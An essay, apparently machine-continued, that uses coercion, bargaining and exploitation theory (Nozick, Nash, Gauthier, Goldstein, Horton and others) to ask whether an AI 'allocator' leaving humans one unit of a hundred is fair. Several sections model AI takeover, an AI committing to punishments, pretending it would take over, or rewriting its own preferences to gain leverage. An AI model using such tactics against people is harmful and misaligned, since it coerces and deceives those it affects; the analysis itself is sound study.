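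Every arrangement stops somebody from doing something they could have done under another. If that is enough for coercion, someone who keeps both kidneys is coercing a patient who needs one. Using the word this broadly would mean we need another way to distinguish serious coercion from the harmless kind. We could reasonably ask what people lose and what else they can do. An allocator that has to leave 100 units alone can still use everything else it has, whereas humans without any units may not be able to eat.

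### The gunman can come back

Anderson (2008) argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that philosophers since Nozick have paid too much attention to the victim's options and too little to the coercer's power. A man with a real gun and a child with a water pistol can both make threats, and both may believe their threats will work, but only the man can coerce anybody. On Anderson's view, coercion means using the kind of power that lets one agent enforce its decisions about what another will do. Force and violence are the clearest examples.

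A baseline describes the victim's position at one moment, but a coercer can change the demand once the victim has given in. Surrendering doesn't necessarily end the gunman's power, and may increase it. Humans who sign away 99 units to keep the last one still face an allocator that can demand that one next week, and they now have fewer resources to resist with. If they had lost the 99 units in a flood instead, they could at least rebuild without facing further demands.

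Anderson also concludes that coercion "need not make the coercee worse off". People sometimes coerce others for their own good, and are sometimes right about what that good is. This weakens the allocator's argument in a way that the baseline tests don't, because the allocator might still have coerced humans even if it could prove that they are better off with 1 unit than they would have been otherwise.

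But coercion in this sense isn't always wrong. Anderson compares the gunman with a police officer who threatens to shoot him unless he leaves his victim alone. Anderson calls both coercive because they use much the same method, and thinks we need a word for what they have in common. An allocator could admit that it is coercive and claim to be like the officer. It would then have to explain what gave it the authority to take 99 units.

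### When nobody proposes anything

In the three-option case, however, the allocator doesn't propose anything. It takes 99 units, leaves 1, and asks humans for nothing. Nozick's definition requires that the coercer communicate with the victim, and that the victim act at least partly to avoid what the coercer has threatened. The humans here haven't made any decision in response to a threat, so by this definition the allocator hasn't coerced them.

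Even "accept 1 unit or have none" may not contain a demand, if accepting just means picking up the unit. A demand requires humans to do something in return, such as giving up their claim to the other 99 units or promising not to resist.

Some philosophers use "coercion" more widely. Kiener separates coercion that works through someone's choices from physical coercion, such as pushing people or locking them up. An allocator that dragged people off their land would be physically coercing them, but one that emptied their bank accounts overnight probably wouldn't be, though they would end up just as poor.

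So theories of coercion can't show that an allocator coerced anyone simply by assigning shares. They do help us choose a baseline, because we can ask whether humans would have faced a threat if the allocator had put the same choice to them. If so, having nothing is worse than the baseline, and the allocator can't count every unit above nothing as a gain. This doesn't prove coercion, but the absence of coercion isn't much of a defence for the allocator, since a pickpocket harms people without coercing them.

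### What if the allocator is entitled to everything?

Under Wertheimer's test, the allocator's proposal is a threat only if humans have a right to more than nothing. The allocator could deny that they have this right by appealing to the simple utilitarian view, described by Shulman and Bostrom, that humans ought to hand everything over to super-beneficiaries. If that view is right, the moralised baseline is 0, so leaving humans with nothing would make them no worse off than the baseline, and the 1 unit looks like a gift.

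The tests now give different answers, depending on who is entitled to the units:

| Test | If humans have a right to their 100 units | If the allocator has a right to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted baseline (the allocator would take all) | Offer | Offer |
| Nozick's rule, with the same prediction | Threat | Offer |
| Frankfurt's comparison with the proposer's absence | Threat | Threat |
| Wertheimer's rights test | Threat | Offer |
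| Zimmerman's prevention test | Coercive offer | Probably a coercive offer |
| Anderson's test of power | Coercion | Coercion |

The last column doesn't show that the allocator would be doing anything wrong. Frankfurt describes a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or go to prison for ten years. The judge threatens the thief with prison but also makes him an offer, because $50 is far less than the judge could fairly have demanded. An allocator that was entitled to 100 units and took only 99 would be in the judge's position.

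An editor tested Zimmerman's view with a similar problem. Suppose Q saves up for a car that he needs for work, and years later P steals it and offers to return it if Q does some unpleasant job. P's offer is clearly coercive. Then suppose instead that Q had stolen the car from P, who has several, and P takes it back before making the same offer. P is again preventing Q from having the car, so the prevention test should count this offer as coercive too. Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure about the second case, and says that if his theory is otherwise sound, we may have to give up some of our intuitions. If humans' 100 units had belonged to the allocator all along, humans would be in the same position as Q in the second case. They might still call the allocator's offer coercive, but they couldn't complain that it had taken their property.

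Utilitarianism doesn't quite support the allocator's claim to have given a gift, though. On a simple utilitarian view, no one is entitled to resources that they could then generously give up. Resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being. If that is with super-beneficiaries, leaving humans 1 unit was a small mistake, and an allocator that sincerely held this view could take no credit for it. The allocator would also have to show that the other units really went to such beings. If it had no experiences of its own and took 99 units to make more paperclips, it acted wrongly by the theory it relied on.

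Nozick thought cases like this count against utilitarianism. In a passage Shulman and Bostrom quote, he imagines "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, and finds it unacceptable that the theory seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Many people who believe in individual rights would say that giving everything you own to such a being is admirable but not a duty, and that it would be wrong for someone else to give it away for you. On their view, the moralised baseline is still 100, however happy the monster would be.

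But humans can't rely only on rejecting utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have strong claims to resources under ordinary principles. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do. If billions of them appear, an equal payment may become too small for a human to live on. If the government instead tries to benefit everyone equally, most of the money will go to digital minds, because they cost much less to keep running. Humans could end up with very little even though nobody had stolen from them.

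Humans could ask for special treatment because they are human, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups and abusing animals. It would be safer for humans to say which resources they have a claim to and why. They have a better claim to the homes they live in than to every asteroid in the solar system. A claim to 100 units that they already hold and depend on is also different from a claim to 100 units of whatever anyone produces in future.

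The allocator may also have created its own claim. It could make a billion digital minds and then say that they need the humans' units more than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom consider what we would do if people could have a baby every few minutes. One possibility is to require prospective parents to put up enough money to support their children before they have them. Under a similar rule, an allocator could make its billion minds only if it could support them with what it already owned.

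## Should a fair division start from what each side could take?

Humans and an allocator may never agree on who has a right to the 100 units. They could bargain instead and treat any terms both accept as fair, but what each side accepts depends on what it would get without a deal. If humans would otherwise get nothing, they will accept very little, so the allocator's worst plan still affects the result.

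The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard theory in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). Two sides can agree on one of many possible deals. If they don't agree, each gets a known amount, and this pair of amounts is the *disagreement point*. Nash wanted a rule for picking a deal that meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both sides. It treats two sides in identical positions identically. It gives the same answer whatever scale we use to measure each side's satisfaction, and its choice stays the same if we remove deals it wouldn't have picked anyway. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

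(A's satisfaction with the deal − A's satisfaction without it) × (B's satisfaction with the deal − B's satisfaction without it)

If each extra unit is worth the same to its owner as the last one, the rule divides the gain from the deal equally.

Suppose humans hold 100 units and an AI system holds none. If they work together, the total rises to 120. The AI could instead seize everything by force, which would destroy 10 units and leave it with 90 and humans with nothing. Nash's rule gives very different answers depending on what we think would happen without a deal:

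| Without a deal | Humans | AI | Gain from a deal | Humans after the deal | AI after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes over | 0 | 90 | 30 | 15 | 105 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | 100 | 0 | 20 | 110 | 10 |

The AI could defend the first row by pointing out that humans get exactly half of the gain, but they still end up with 85 units fewer than they started with.

Nash's rule can give desperate people even less, because it is based on satisfaction rather than units. Humans with nothing would probably value their first few units much more than later ones. Suppose their satisfaction rises with the square root of the number of units they have, while the AI's rises in direct proportion. If bargaining starts from takeover, the rule then gives humans 10 units instead of 15. The first few units meet most of their need, so they have less to gain by holding out for more and a lot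 to lose if the talks fail.

Nash was working out what two rational bargainers could expect from a deal, not what they deserved. His rule takes the disagreement point (what each side gets without a deal) as given, so we can't use it to decide whether that point should be a takeover.

### When each side chooses its threat

In "Two-Person Cooperative Games" (1953), Nash let the two sides choose the disagreement point themselves. Each side first commits to what it will do if they can't agree, and then they bargain. The model assumes that they have to carry out these threats if the talks fail. In the example, if they divide the gain equally, the result is:

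humans' share = ½ × (120 + what humans get without a deal − what the AI gets without a deal)

The AI therefore does best by choosing the threat that would put it furthest ahead of humans, even if it would lose something by carrying it out. Suppose that after taking over, the AI could punish humans in a way they would give up 20 units to avoid, but would lose 10 units itself by doing so. Humans might also have a threat, such as sabotaging their own factories so that a takeover would leave the AI with only 50 units.

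| Without a deal | Humans | AI | Humans after the deal | AI after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Takeover with punishment | −20 | 80 | 10 | 110 |
| Takeover with sabotage | 0 | 50 | 35 | 85 |

The AI would never choose the punishment for its own sake, since a plain takeover would leave it 10 units better off than the punishment would. But committing to the punishment gets it 5 more units in the deal. In Nash's model the two sides always reach an agreement, so neither carries out its threats, but the threats still determine what each side gets.

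This gives both sides a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of the torture curse from the Harry Potter books. If I would pay $1,000 to stop you from doing something you don't care about, splitting the gain equally lets you charge me $500 for not doing it. An allocator could similarly profit from having weapons, even if it never used them.

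Nash's threats are mild in that they only move the starting point and aren't tied to any particular deal, as the economist Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He thinks a side that could irrevocably commit itself to a specific demand would easily win. For example, an AI might rig the 100 units to explode unless humans agreed to let it have 119 of the 120. Humans would then have to choose between 1 unit and nothing. But if humans could make such a commitment first, they could leave the AI with 1 unit. It is hard to see how rigging the explosives first could make either division fair.

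### Buchanan starts from anarchy

The economist James Buchanan still thought that agreements should start from something like the balance of power. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines people living without laws. They spend some of their effort on making things and the rest on stealing from one another or guarding what they have. Eventually, nobody can do better by dividing their effort differently. Everyone could then gain by agreeing to disarm, because they could stop wasting effort on theft and defence. Property rights begin with this agreement and reflect how well each person was doing under anarchy.

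Buchanan accepts that if some people are much stronger than others, their agreement might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence. The allocator does something close to this when it leaves humans a little.

Buchanan thinks people have to start from where they are, and he doesn't want to impose his own idea of a just starting point on them. He doesn't say that the strong deserve more. He also worries that an agreement will be unstable if it gives the strong less than they could get by going back to anarchy, because they will have a reason to break it. In the example, an AI that agreed to 10 units could get 90 by taking over. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, humans would have to reduce the chance of success to less than 1 in 9 for the AI to expect more from keeping the agreement.

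This is a good reason to make a takeover difficult, but a poor reason to call the AI's 105 units fair. If humans later learned how to sabotage the AI's factories, the same appeal to stability would entitle them to renegotiate and raise their share from 15 units to 35, so an allocator that relies on Buchanan's argument couldn't expect them to keep to the original deal.

### Gauthier's freed slaves

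The philosopher David Gauthier replied to Buchanan in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) with a story about a society of masters and slaves. The masters spend a lot on controlling their slaves by force, and the slaves suffer for it. Both groups would be better off than under slavery if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves promised to go on serving them. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, since they agreed to it only because of the force that the masters have now given up.

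Gauthier concludes that people can't expect others to comply willingly with a deal whose terms depend on coercion. He therefore excludes gains from coercion from the starting point. Nobody may improve their position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. This gives much the same result as the moralised baseline, but Gauthier tries to derive it from what rational people would willingly accept. In the example, humans would have had 100 units without the AI, so bargaining starts there. Gauthier's own rule for dividing the gain also gives humans 110 units and the AI 10 in this case.

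He also thinks being too willing to comply is dangerous. If humans honour every deal better than ruin, an allocator can gain by threatening to ruin them.

An allocator might answer that it doesn't need anyone's willing compliance. Gauthier's masters wanted to stop paying for whips and guards and still have servants, but an AI could make its deal with humans and keep its weapons. If humans resented the deal so much that they refused to help produce the extra 20 units, there would still be 100 units to divide. A takeover would leave the AI with 90, so dividing the gain equally would give it 95 and humans 5. The AI would get 10 units less than with full cooperation, but far more than Gauthier's 10. His argument from self-interest works best between parties of roughly equal strength, which the allocator and humans are not. It may still be wrong for the allocator to profit from coercion, but it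 would need some reason other than its own interests to care.

Gauthier's starting point can also be harsh on the weak. His rule forbids making people worse off but doesn't require anyone to help them. He accepts that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, and that she may not even take his crumbs. Under his rule, if humans had nothing before the AI arrived and the AI produced everything by itself, humans would have no claim to a share of it.

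The rule could also count against humans. Suppose 20 of their 100 units came from making the AI work for nothing, and the AI can have a claim to what it produces. Humans would then be in the position of the masters in Gauthier's story. Without their coercion, they would start with 80 units and the AI with 20, so an equal division of the further gain of 20 would leave humans with 90 and the AI with 30. The AI's 30 is still far below 105, but humans can't assume that their current holdings are the right starting point.

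### Would an AI rather make a deal than fight?

If a takeover would destroy resources, both sides can do better by agreeing on a division first. Political scientists call this idea the *bargaining model of war*. The philosopher Goldstein uses it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to ask when AI systems and humans would fight. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans.

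In this model, each side compares a guaranteed share with its chance of winning everything, minus what it would lose by fighting. Suppose there are 100 units, the AI has a 60% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 10 units' worth of value for each side, whoever wins. The AI can then expect 50 units from fighting and humans 30. Any division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 units is therefore better for both than war.

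Goldstein thinks several things could prevent a deal, including disagreement about who would win. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance and humans think they have a 50% chance, the AI wants at least 70 units and humans want at least 40. That adds up to 110 units when only 100 are available, even though the two sides could agree on a division if they knew the true odds.

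Changes in power are another problem. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war today but will soon have a 90% chance. Humans can expect 30 units from fighting now. If they wait, the AI could expect 80 from a war, so humans can hope to keep at most 20. The AI can promise not to exploit its later strength, but it may have no way to make the promise binding. Humans might then attack first, even though the war would waste 20 units.

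Goldstein's third worry is that the two sides may find it hard to agree on limits once they are fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or treat prisoners decently because both have cities and prisoners to protect, but an AI system may have neither. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, and making them more like humans, perhaps by giving them their own territory.

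In their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI systems basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Their main reason is human safety, not the welfare of the AI systems. If humans can switch off an AI or take whatever it has, it gains little by staying peaceful, and each side has a reason to attack first. With enforceable rights, the two sides can trade, and the prospect of further trade gives both a reason to stay at peace. Suppose the AI in the example could keep 10 units every year. After ten years it would have 100, more than the 90 it could get from a takeover, if we ignore what it could do with those 90 units in the meantime.

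Legal rights of this kind would make Gauthier's division more stable while still giving the AI 10 units rather than 105. But they work only if the AI gains something from trading with humans and would lose something by attacking them. Goldstein says that his model doesn't apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as nobody uses game theory to explain why people step on anthills. If the takeover in the example destroyed nothing, the AI could take all 100 units, and an equal division of the 20 units that human cooperation adds would leave humans with 10 of the 120. If their cooperation added nothing, humans would get nothing.

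Shulman and Bostrom warn about "might makes right", but they also explain why basing shares on bargaining power can be appealing. They start from the problem of comparing how strongly different minds want things. One solution is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, but then a thermostat might count as much as a person, and powerful agents with good alternatives might not cooperate if they counted no more than agents with none. Weighting by bargaining power could secure their cooperation and stop super-beneficiaries from claiming more than their power would get them. However, it gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power. Humans who relied on it while they were strong would need a different principle if they became weak.

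### Threats and warnings

Another way to limit the influence of power is to leave threats out of the starting point, which requires knowing which plans count as threats. Philosophers usually compare the plan with a baseline, as with the slave-owner's beatings, but writers on strategy ask whether the speaker would want to carry the plan out.

Schelling defines a threat as saying you will do something that you would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. If I threaten to blow us both up unless you close the window, you will ignore me unless I have left myself no choice. He suggests calling it a "warning" if the speaker would have a reason to carry out the plan anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is then a warning, but telling him that you will shoot him is a threat.

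The law professor Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, makes a similar distinction in a theory of when American courts should refuse to enforce agreements. He calls a threat *contrived* if the person making it would not have done the threatened act had threats been impossible. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. If it would have stopped them anyway, banning the threat means that the deliveries stop without the two sides having a chance to agree on something better. But if the supplier would have kept delivering, the ban protects the customer.

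Elhauge thinks it doesn't matter whether the speaker is bluffing. People sometimes carry out contrived threats because they are angry or want to protect their reputation, even though they wouldn't have done the act if they hadn't threatened it.

An allocator that wants humans' units for its own use is giving a warning in both senses. It has a reason to carry out its plan, because it would get 90 units from a takeover, and it would do the same if humans couldn't understand it, so the plan isn't a way of influencing them. The punishment in the earlier example, by contrast, is a threat, because the AI would lose 10 units by carrying it out and would do so only to get better terms. If we exclude such threats, the humans' share rises from 10 units to 15, which still leaves the AI with 105.

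Elhauge wouldn't necessarily enforce that deal. His test applies only to otherwise lawful acts, because courts don't need it to condemn a threat to do something illegal. If taking humans' property is illegal, the allocator can't defend its deal by showing that it would have taken everything.

Excluding strategic threats could hurt humans. If sabotaging their factories would leave humans at all worse off, and they would do it only to discourage a takeover, then their plan is also a threat. Excluding it lowers their share from 35 units to 15. Schelling applies the word to military deterrence and to most of society's threats to prosecute criminals, so a threat in this sense isn't necessarily wrong.

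### Refusing to give in

People who study these problems often recommend never giving in to threats. If an AI expects humans to ignore its threats, it has no reason to make ones that would leave it worse off if it carried them out. This policy doesn't work against an allocator that wants the units for itself, because it gains from taking them however humans respond.

A more flexible strategy is to refuse unfair deals often enough that the AI has no reason to demand them. Suppose the AI can't take over, and it demands 15 of the 20 units that cooperation would add instead of a fair 10. If humans accept with a probability slightly below two thirds, the AI can expect slightly less than the 10 units it would get by asking for a fair share. If humans refuse, neither side gets any of the 20 units, but humans still have their original 100.

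Now suppose the AI can take over and demands 105 units. It gets 90 if humans refuse, so it can expect at least 90 however often they do. No pattern of refusals can make Gauthier's 10 units a better option for it. Humans would have to reduce what the AI gains from a takeover, and refusing a deal doesn't do that.

An AI that would prefer not to take over therefore has a reason to pretend that it would take over. If humans believe it, they will treat its threat as a warning and may accept its terms. Goldstein worries about the problem of measuring what AI systems can do, but humans also face the problem of finding out what those systems want.

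An AI could also turn a threat into a warning by changing what it wants. Diffractor suggests limiting the disagreement point to plans that each side would really choose if the talks failed, given the other side's plan. This excludes the punishment but not the takeover. A reply to the post points out that agents would then have a reason to alter their preferences before bargaining. An AI that gained nothing from punishing humans could modify itself to enjoy it. Schelling describes how one could instead get the same effect by giving the power to punish to sadists. Elhauge's test handles these tricks better because it is based on what would have happened if threats had been impossible. A threat is still contrived if the AI changed its preferences, or handed over control, only to make the threat believable.

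### A rule that ignores punishments

The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is a more ambitious attempt to stop people from gaining by making threats. It is easiest to understand when only one side has a decision to make. Suppose the AI can choose between working with humans and taking over, and humans can only offer it a share of what they get. Working together produces 120 units, all of which go to humans unless they give some away. If they gave the AI nothing, it would take over and get 90. Humans therefore give it slightly more than 90 units and keep almost 30.

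If the AI invents a punishment, its share doesn't change, because the most it could get for itself is still 90 units and humans only have to match that. Under Nash's 1953 model, the same punishment would have gained it 5 units.

When both sides have decisions to make, the rule considers what would happen if each of them moved first. The side that moves first assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself in response. It can pay the other side just enough to do what is best for both of them together, and keep the rest of the gain. Averaging over the two orders gives this formula:

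A's share = ½ × (largest possible total + most A could keep by moving first − most B could keep by moving first)

In the example, humans could keep 30 units by moving first and the AI could keep 90, so humans get ½ × (120 + 30 − 90) = 30.

The rule isn't completely immune to threats. An AI would gain nothing by threatening a punishment that made every human choice equally worse, but it could still gain by threatening one that it would impose only if humans made a choice it disliked. A crueller punishment wouldn't automatically gain it more, because the extra gain would depend on how much better the humans' new choice was for the AI.

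The ROSE value can also give little to the side doing the work. If the AI couldn't take over and didn't mind helping, humans would have to give it almost nothing for producing an extra 20 units. Similarly, a baker with a loaf that would otherwise go in the bin would get about a cent for it. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, when the cost of the flour still mattered.

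The table below shows how the rules discussed so far divide the 120 units, with the humans' share first in each cell. It leaves out sabotage, and the last column shows the case where the AI can neither take over nor punish anyone.

| Rule | AI can take over | AI can also punish | AI can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's 1953 model | 15 / 105 | 10 / 110 | 110 / 10 |
| Diffractor's suggestion | 15 / 105 | 15 / 105 | 110 / 10 |
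| ROSE value | 30 / 90 | 30 / 90 | 120 / 0 |
| Gauthier's starting point | 110 / 10 | 110 / 10 | 110 / 10 |

Gauthier's rule is the only one here that gives the AI nothing extra for being able to take over. He asks whether the AI would leave humans worse off than they would have been without it, so it doesn't matter whether the AI wants the units for itself or is only trying to frighten people.

The other rules can discourage an AI from threatening pointless destruction, but they have the strange effect of rewarding it for wanting what humans have. Suppose a different AI could destroy the humans' 100 units but had no way to use them. Nash's 1953 model would give it 60 of the 120 units, Diffractor's suggestion would give it 10, and the ROSE value would give it practically nothing. An AI that could seize and use the units would get 105, 105 and 90 under the same three rules.

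## Can an arrangement that benefits humans still exploit them?

Even if everyone accepts a baseline on which the allocator's share leaves humans better off, humans could still complain that the allocator exploited them, meaning that it took unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer pointed out in *Exploitation* (1996) that one side can exploit the other in a deal that benefits both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert. A stranger charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She would die without it, so buying it leaves her far better off, and the seller is better off too. But she is worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Wertheimer thinks it hardly matters whether we say the seller made her worse off than she should have been, or made her better off but not by enough.

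An exploiter has to get something from the victim. In the three-option case the allocator takes 99 units, and "robbery" is a better word for that. For a case where exploitation is the main complaint, suppose an asteroid destroys everything humans own. The allocator had nothing to do with it, and has a billion units that it made from metal in space. It offers humans 1 unit, just enough to live on, if they permanently give up any claim to the rest of the solar system. The end of that claim is worth 1,000 units to the allocator. Humans accept, and both sides gain.

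### What would a fair price be?

On one view, a fair deal splits the gain equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this standard gives the wrong result in the hiker's case. If she values her life at $1 million, the sale creates a gain of about $1 million, and she gets 99.9% of it, so by this standard she is exploiting the man who sold her the water. Humans would likewise be exploiting the allocator, since their one unit keeps them all alive and the allocator gains only 999.

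Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder suggest that a deal is fair if it meets the other side's basic needs. The allocator's offer barely passes this test. But rich people can cheat one another over the price of a yacht, so meeting someone's basic needs isn't enough to make a deal fair.

Wertheimer takes the fair price to be what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine if that was the going rate there and people could afford it, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually cost £100. If there were several water sellers in the desert, the hiker would pay only a few dollars. Similarly, if several AI systems were bidding for the humans' claim, humans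 might get nearly 1,000 units for it.

This answer is the most useful of the three for humans, but a market price depends on what people own before they trade. Wertheimer himself says that his price may not be just, all things considered.

The economist John Roemer defines exploitation directly in terms of ownership. Roughly, one group exploits another if it dominates that group, the dominated group would be better off leaving with certain assets, and the dominant group would be worse off if they left. The kind of exploitation depends on which assets they would take. Feudal serfs, for example, would have been better off leaving with their own land and labour, assuming that the lord's "protection" was worthless. The three-option case fits this pattern, because the allocator takes 99 units in exchange for protection from the allocator itself, and humans would be better off leaving with their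 own 100 units.

Roemer's test for *capitalist* exploitation lets people leave with an equal share per head of everything that can be bought and sold. The result here depends on the number of digital minds. Under Shulman and Bostrom's policy (C), humans get 0.01% of all resources. If 8 billion humans live alongside 8 billion digital minds, an equal share for humans would be half, which is far more than 0.01%. But if there are 80 trillion digital minds with the same claim as humans, 0.01% is almost exactly an equal share.

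### The non-worseness claim

Exploiters have a good reply to this. Suppose someone drives a truckload of generators to a town after a hurricane and sells them at inflated prices. Nobody would have blamed him for staying at home. The buyers are glad to have the generators, and he hasn't lied to anyone or forced anyone to buy. So how can he be acting worse than the people who helped nobody?

Wertheimer calls the idea behind this reply the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that if I have a right not to deal with you, and you consent to a deal that benefits us both, then making that deal can't be morally worse than not dealing with you at all, even if its terms are unfair. Writers on the subject usually add that the deal must not hurt anyone else.

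People often associate the claim with Wertheimer because he stated it so clearly. But *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) notes that he presented it as an exploiter's argument and rejects it himself. Matt Zwolinski, its main defender, has used it to defend sweatshops and high prices after disasters. Zwolinski (2009) argues that it supports the view that such prices are permissible, even if it doesn't show that the sellers are virtuous.

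Zwolinski points out that most people in rich countries do nothing for a poor worker abroad, while a sweatshop owner gives her a better job than she could otherwise get. Anyone who condemns the owner but not those who do nothing needs what Wertheimer calls an *interaction principle*, a rule that people who help others by dealing with them take on duties they could have avoided by staying away. Zwolinski thinks such a rule is unfair because it puts an extra burden on someone already doing more than morality requires. In a later paper with Benjamin Powell, he grants that a relationship can create new duties but says that workers can waive them. A worker has a good reason to do so if she would rather have a job without those duties than no job.

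An allocator could use this argument. It is better than the five-step argument because it compares the deal with something the allocator supposedly had a right to do, rather than with the worst thing it might have done.

### Does the claim cover an allocator?

*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022) argues against the nonworseness claim and lists three conditions for it: the deal must benefit both sides, be voluntary, and have no bad effects on anyone else. The right not to deal is a further condition.

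The three-option case meets almost none of them. Humans didn't agree to anything. They would have kept their 100 units if the allocator had refused to deal with them, so they didn't benefit compared with no deal. The allocator can't count taking everything as refusing to deal with humans, any more than a burglar can count emptying a house as refusing to deal with its owners.

The alternative in "Accept 1 unit or have none" is still robbery if humans would have none only because the allocator will take what they have, even though the proposal looks a little more like a deal. That remains true if the allocator takes the units first and makes its offer the next day. Similarly, Zimmerman's kidnapper had no right to leave Q to starve on the beach, because he had put Q there.

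The deal after the asteroid comes much closer, because the allocator didn't make humans poor and they have agreed to its terms. The first of two remaining doubts is whether their agreement settles what the allocator owes them. Faraci imagines that I owe you $100 and offer you $50, which you take because you have no way of getting the rest. Your acceptance doesn't cancel my debt for the other $50. Similarly, if fairness requires the allocator to give humans 500 units for their claim, it may still owe them more after they agree to 1 unit.

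The other doubt is whether an allocator with a billion units may refuse to help people who need just one. Horton's reply to the non-worseness claim, discussed below, depends on this question.

### A deal that is wrong to make and wrong to stop

Faraci accepts that the exploiter had no duty to deal, but argues that the deal can still be wrong. He argues that nobody can defend the non-worseness claim without relying on a particular moral theory, such as one on which only welfare and autonomy matter, though he doesn't say the claim is false. In his example, Owner offers Employee a full-time job at a wage too low to cover food and shelter. Owner could easily pay more, since the wage is a small fraction of the profit Employee's work brings in. Employee has no better option and takes the job. Faraci thinks Owner acts wrongly, but that other people shouldn't do anything that would make Owner withdraw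 the offer.

These two judgements seem to conflict, because if outsiders shouldn't stop the deal, it's hard to see why Owner shouldn't make it. Faraci answers that Owner and outsiders have different options. Owner can hire Employee at a fair wage. Outsiders can't bring that about (he assumes that they may not force Owner to hire anyone), so they can only allow the unfair job or prevent it. Someone might therefore consistently hold that nobody has to help others, that anyone who does share out a benefit must share it fairly if they can, and that outsiders should put the worker's welfare first when they can't also get her fair terms.

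Zwolinski finds it puzzling that giving some help could be worse than giving none. Faraci agrees that some rules of this kind would be bizarre, such as a rule that you needn't give to charity but must give at least 10% of your income if you give anything. He thinks Owner's case is different from charity because Owner and Employee produce something together, and Owner keeps too much of it.

The same reply works against the allocator if humans contribute something. In the deal after the asteroid, they supply a claim worth 1,000 units and get 1 unit for it. But if the allocator gave them the unit and asked for nothing in return, there would be no joint product to divide. The allocator would be stingy, but Faraci's argument wouldn't show that it had been unfair.

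His view also has a sensible implication for bystanders. Another AI system that could block the deal but not improve it should let it go ahead, and the allocator couldn't cite that decision as evidence that the terms were fair.

Sometimes, though, outsiders can secure better terms for the weaker party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rescuer with no competitors. If the law forbids exorbitant prices, the rescuer may well keep rescuing people for a reasonable fee, because that is still better than no fee. Similarly, an allocator that values the humans' claim at 1,000 units would still gain from paying 500, so a legal minimum of 500 could raise the humans' share without preventing the deal. But someone would have to enforce the law against the allocator.

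### Perhaps refusing to deal is wrong too

In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) asks whether we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. In his main example, which Muñoz sets out step by step in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, a stranger called Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, with no breaks, and he would eagerly accept.

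It seems wrong to exploit Bob, and it seems permissible to keep your money. It also seems that you ought to choose a permissible option over a wrong one. But then you ought to keep your money and let Bob go blind, which is the outcome he wants least.

Horton's solution is to deny that you may keep your money. Bob's work is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could offer him shorter hours and decent conditions until you only just broke even. That would leave you no worse off than walking away. Horton thinks it is wrong not to save someone from serious harm if you can do so without making anyone worse off or breaking any other moral rule. On this view, exploiting Bob is no worse than abandoning him, but only because both are wrong.

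Muñoz objects that breaking even may be impossible. Hong Kong lets in many foreign domestic workers who work up to 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they lose a job and can't find another within two weeks. He thinks this is clearly exploitative, though no worse than closing the border. But it is hard to say what terms would leave Hong Kong exactly as well off as if it had admitted nobody, and voters might not accept them. If your only options were to keep the $1,000, give it away or exploit Bob, exploiting him would still seem wrong, and Horton's principle couldn't explain why.

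This objection is weaker against an allocator, which can choose almost any number. After the asteroid, it could pay humans 1,000 units for their claim and be no worse off than if it had never spoken to them. On Horton's principle, it therefore has no right to walk away, so it can't use the non-worseness claim.

### One child or two

Horton had already raised a similar puzzle in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can walk away, or you can hold open a small gap, which will save one child but crush both your arms. You can just as easily hold open a bigger gap, which will save both children and crush your arms in the same way.

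Most people think you may walk away, because losing both arms is too much to demand. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. But suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. If you ought to choose a permissible option over a wrong one, you ought to save neither, which seems implausible because it means letting a child die whom you were willing to save.

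Horton argues that what you may do depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you weren't willing to lose your arms for anyone, you could walk away. Since you are willing to lose them for one child, that loss is no excuse for leaving the other, and you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you should at least save one.

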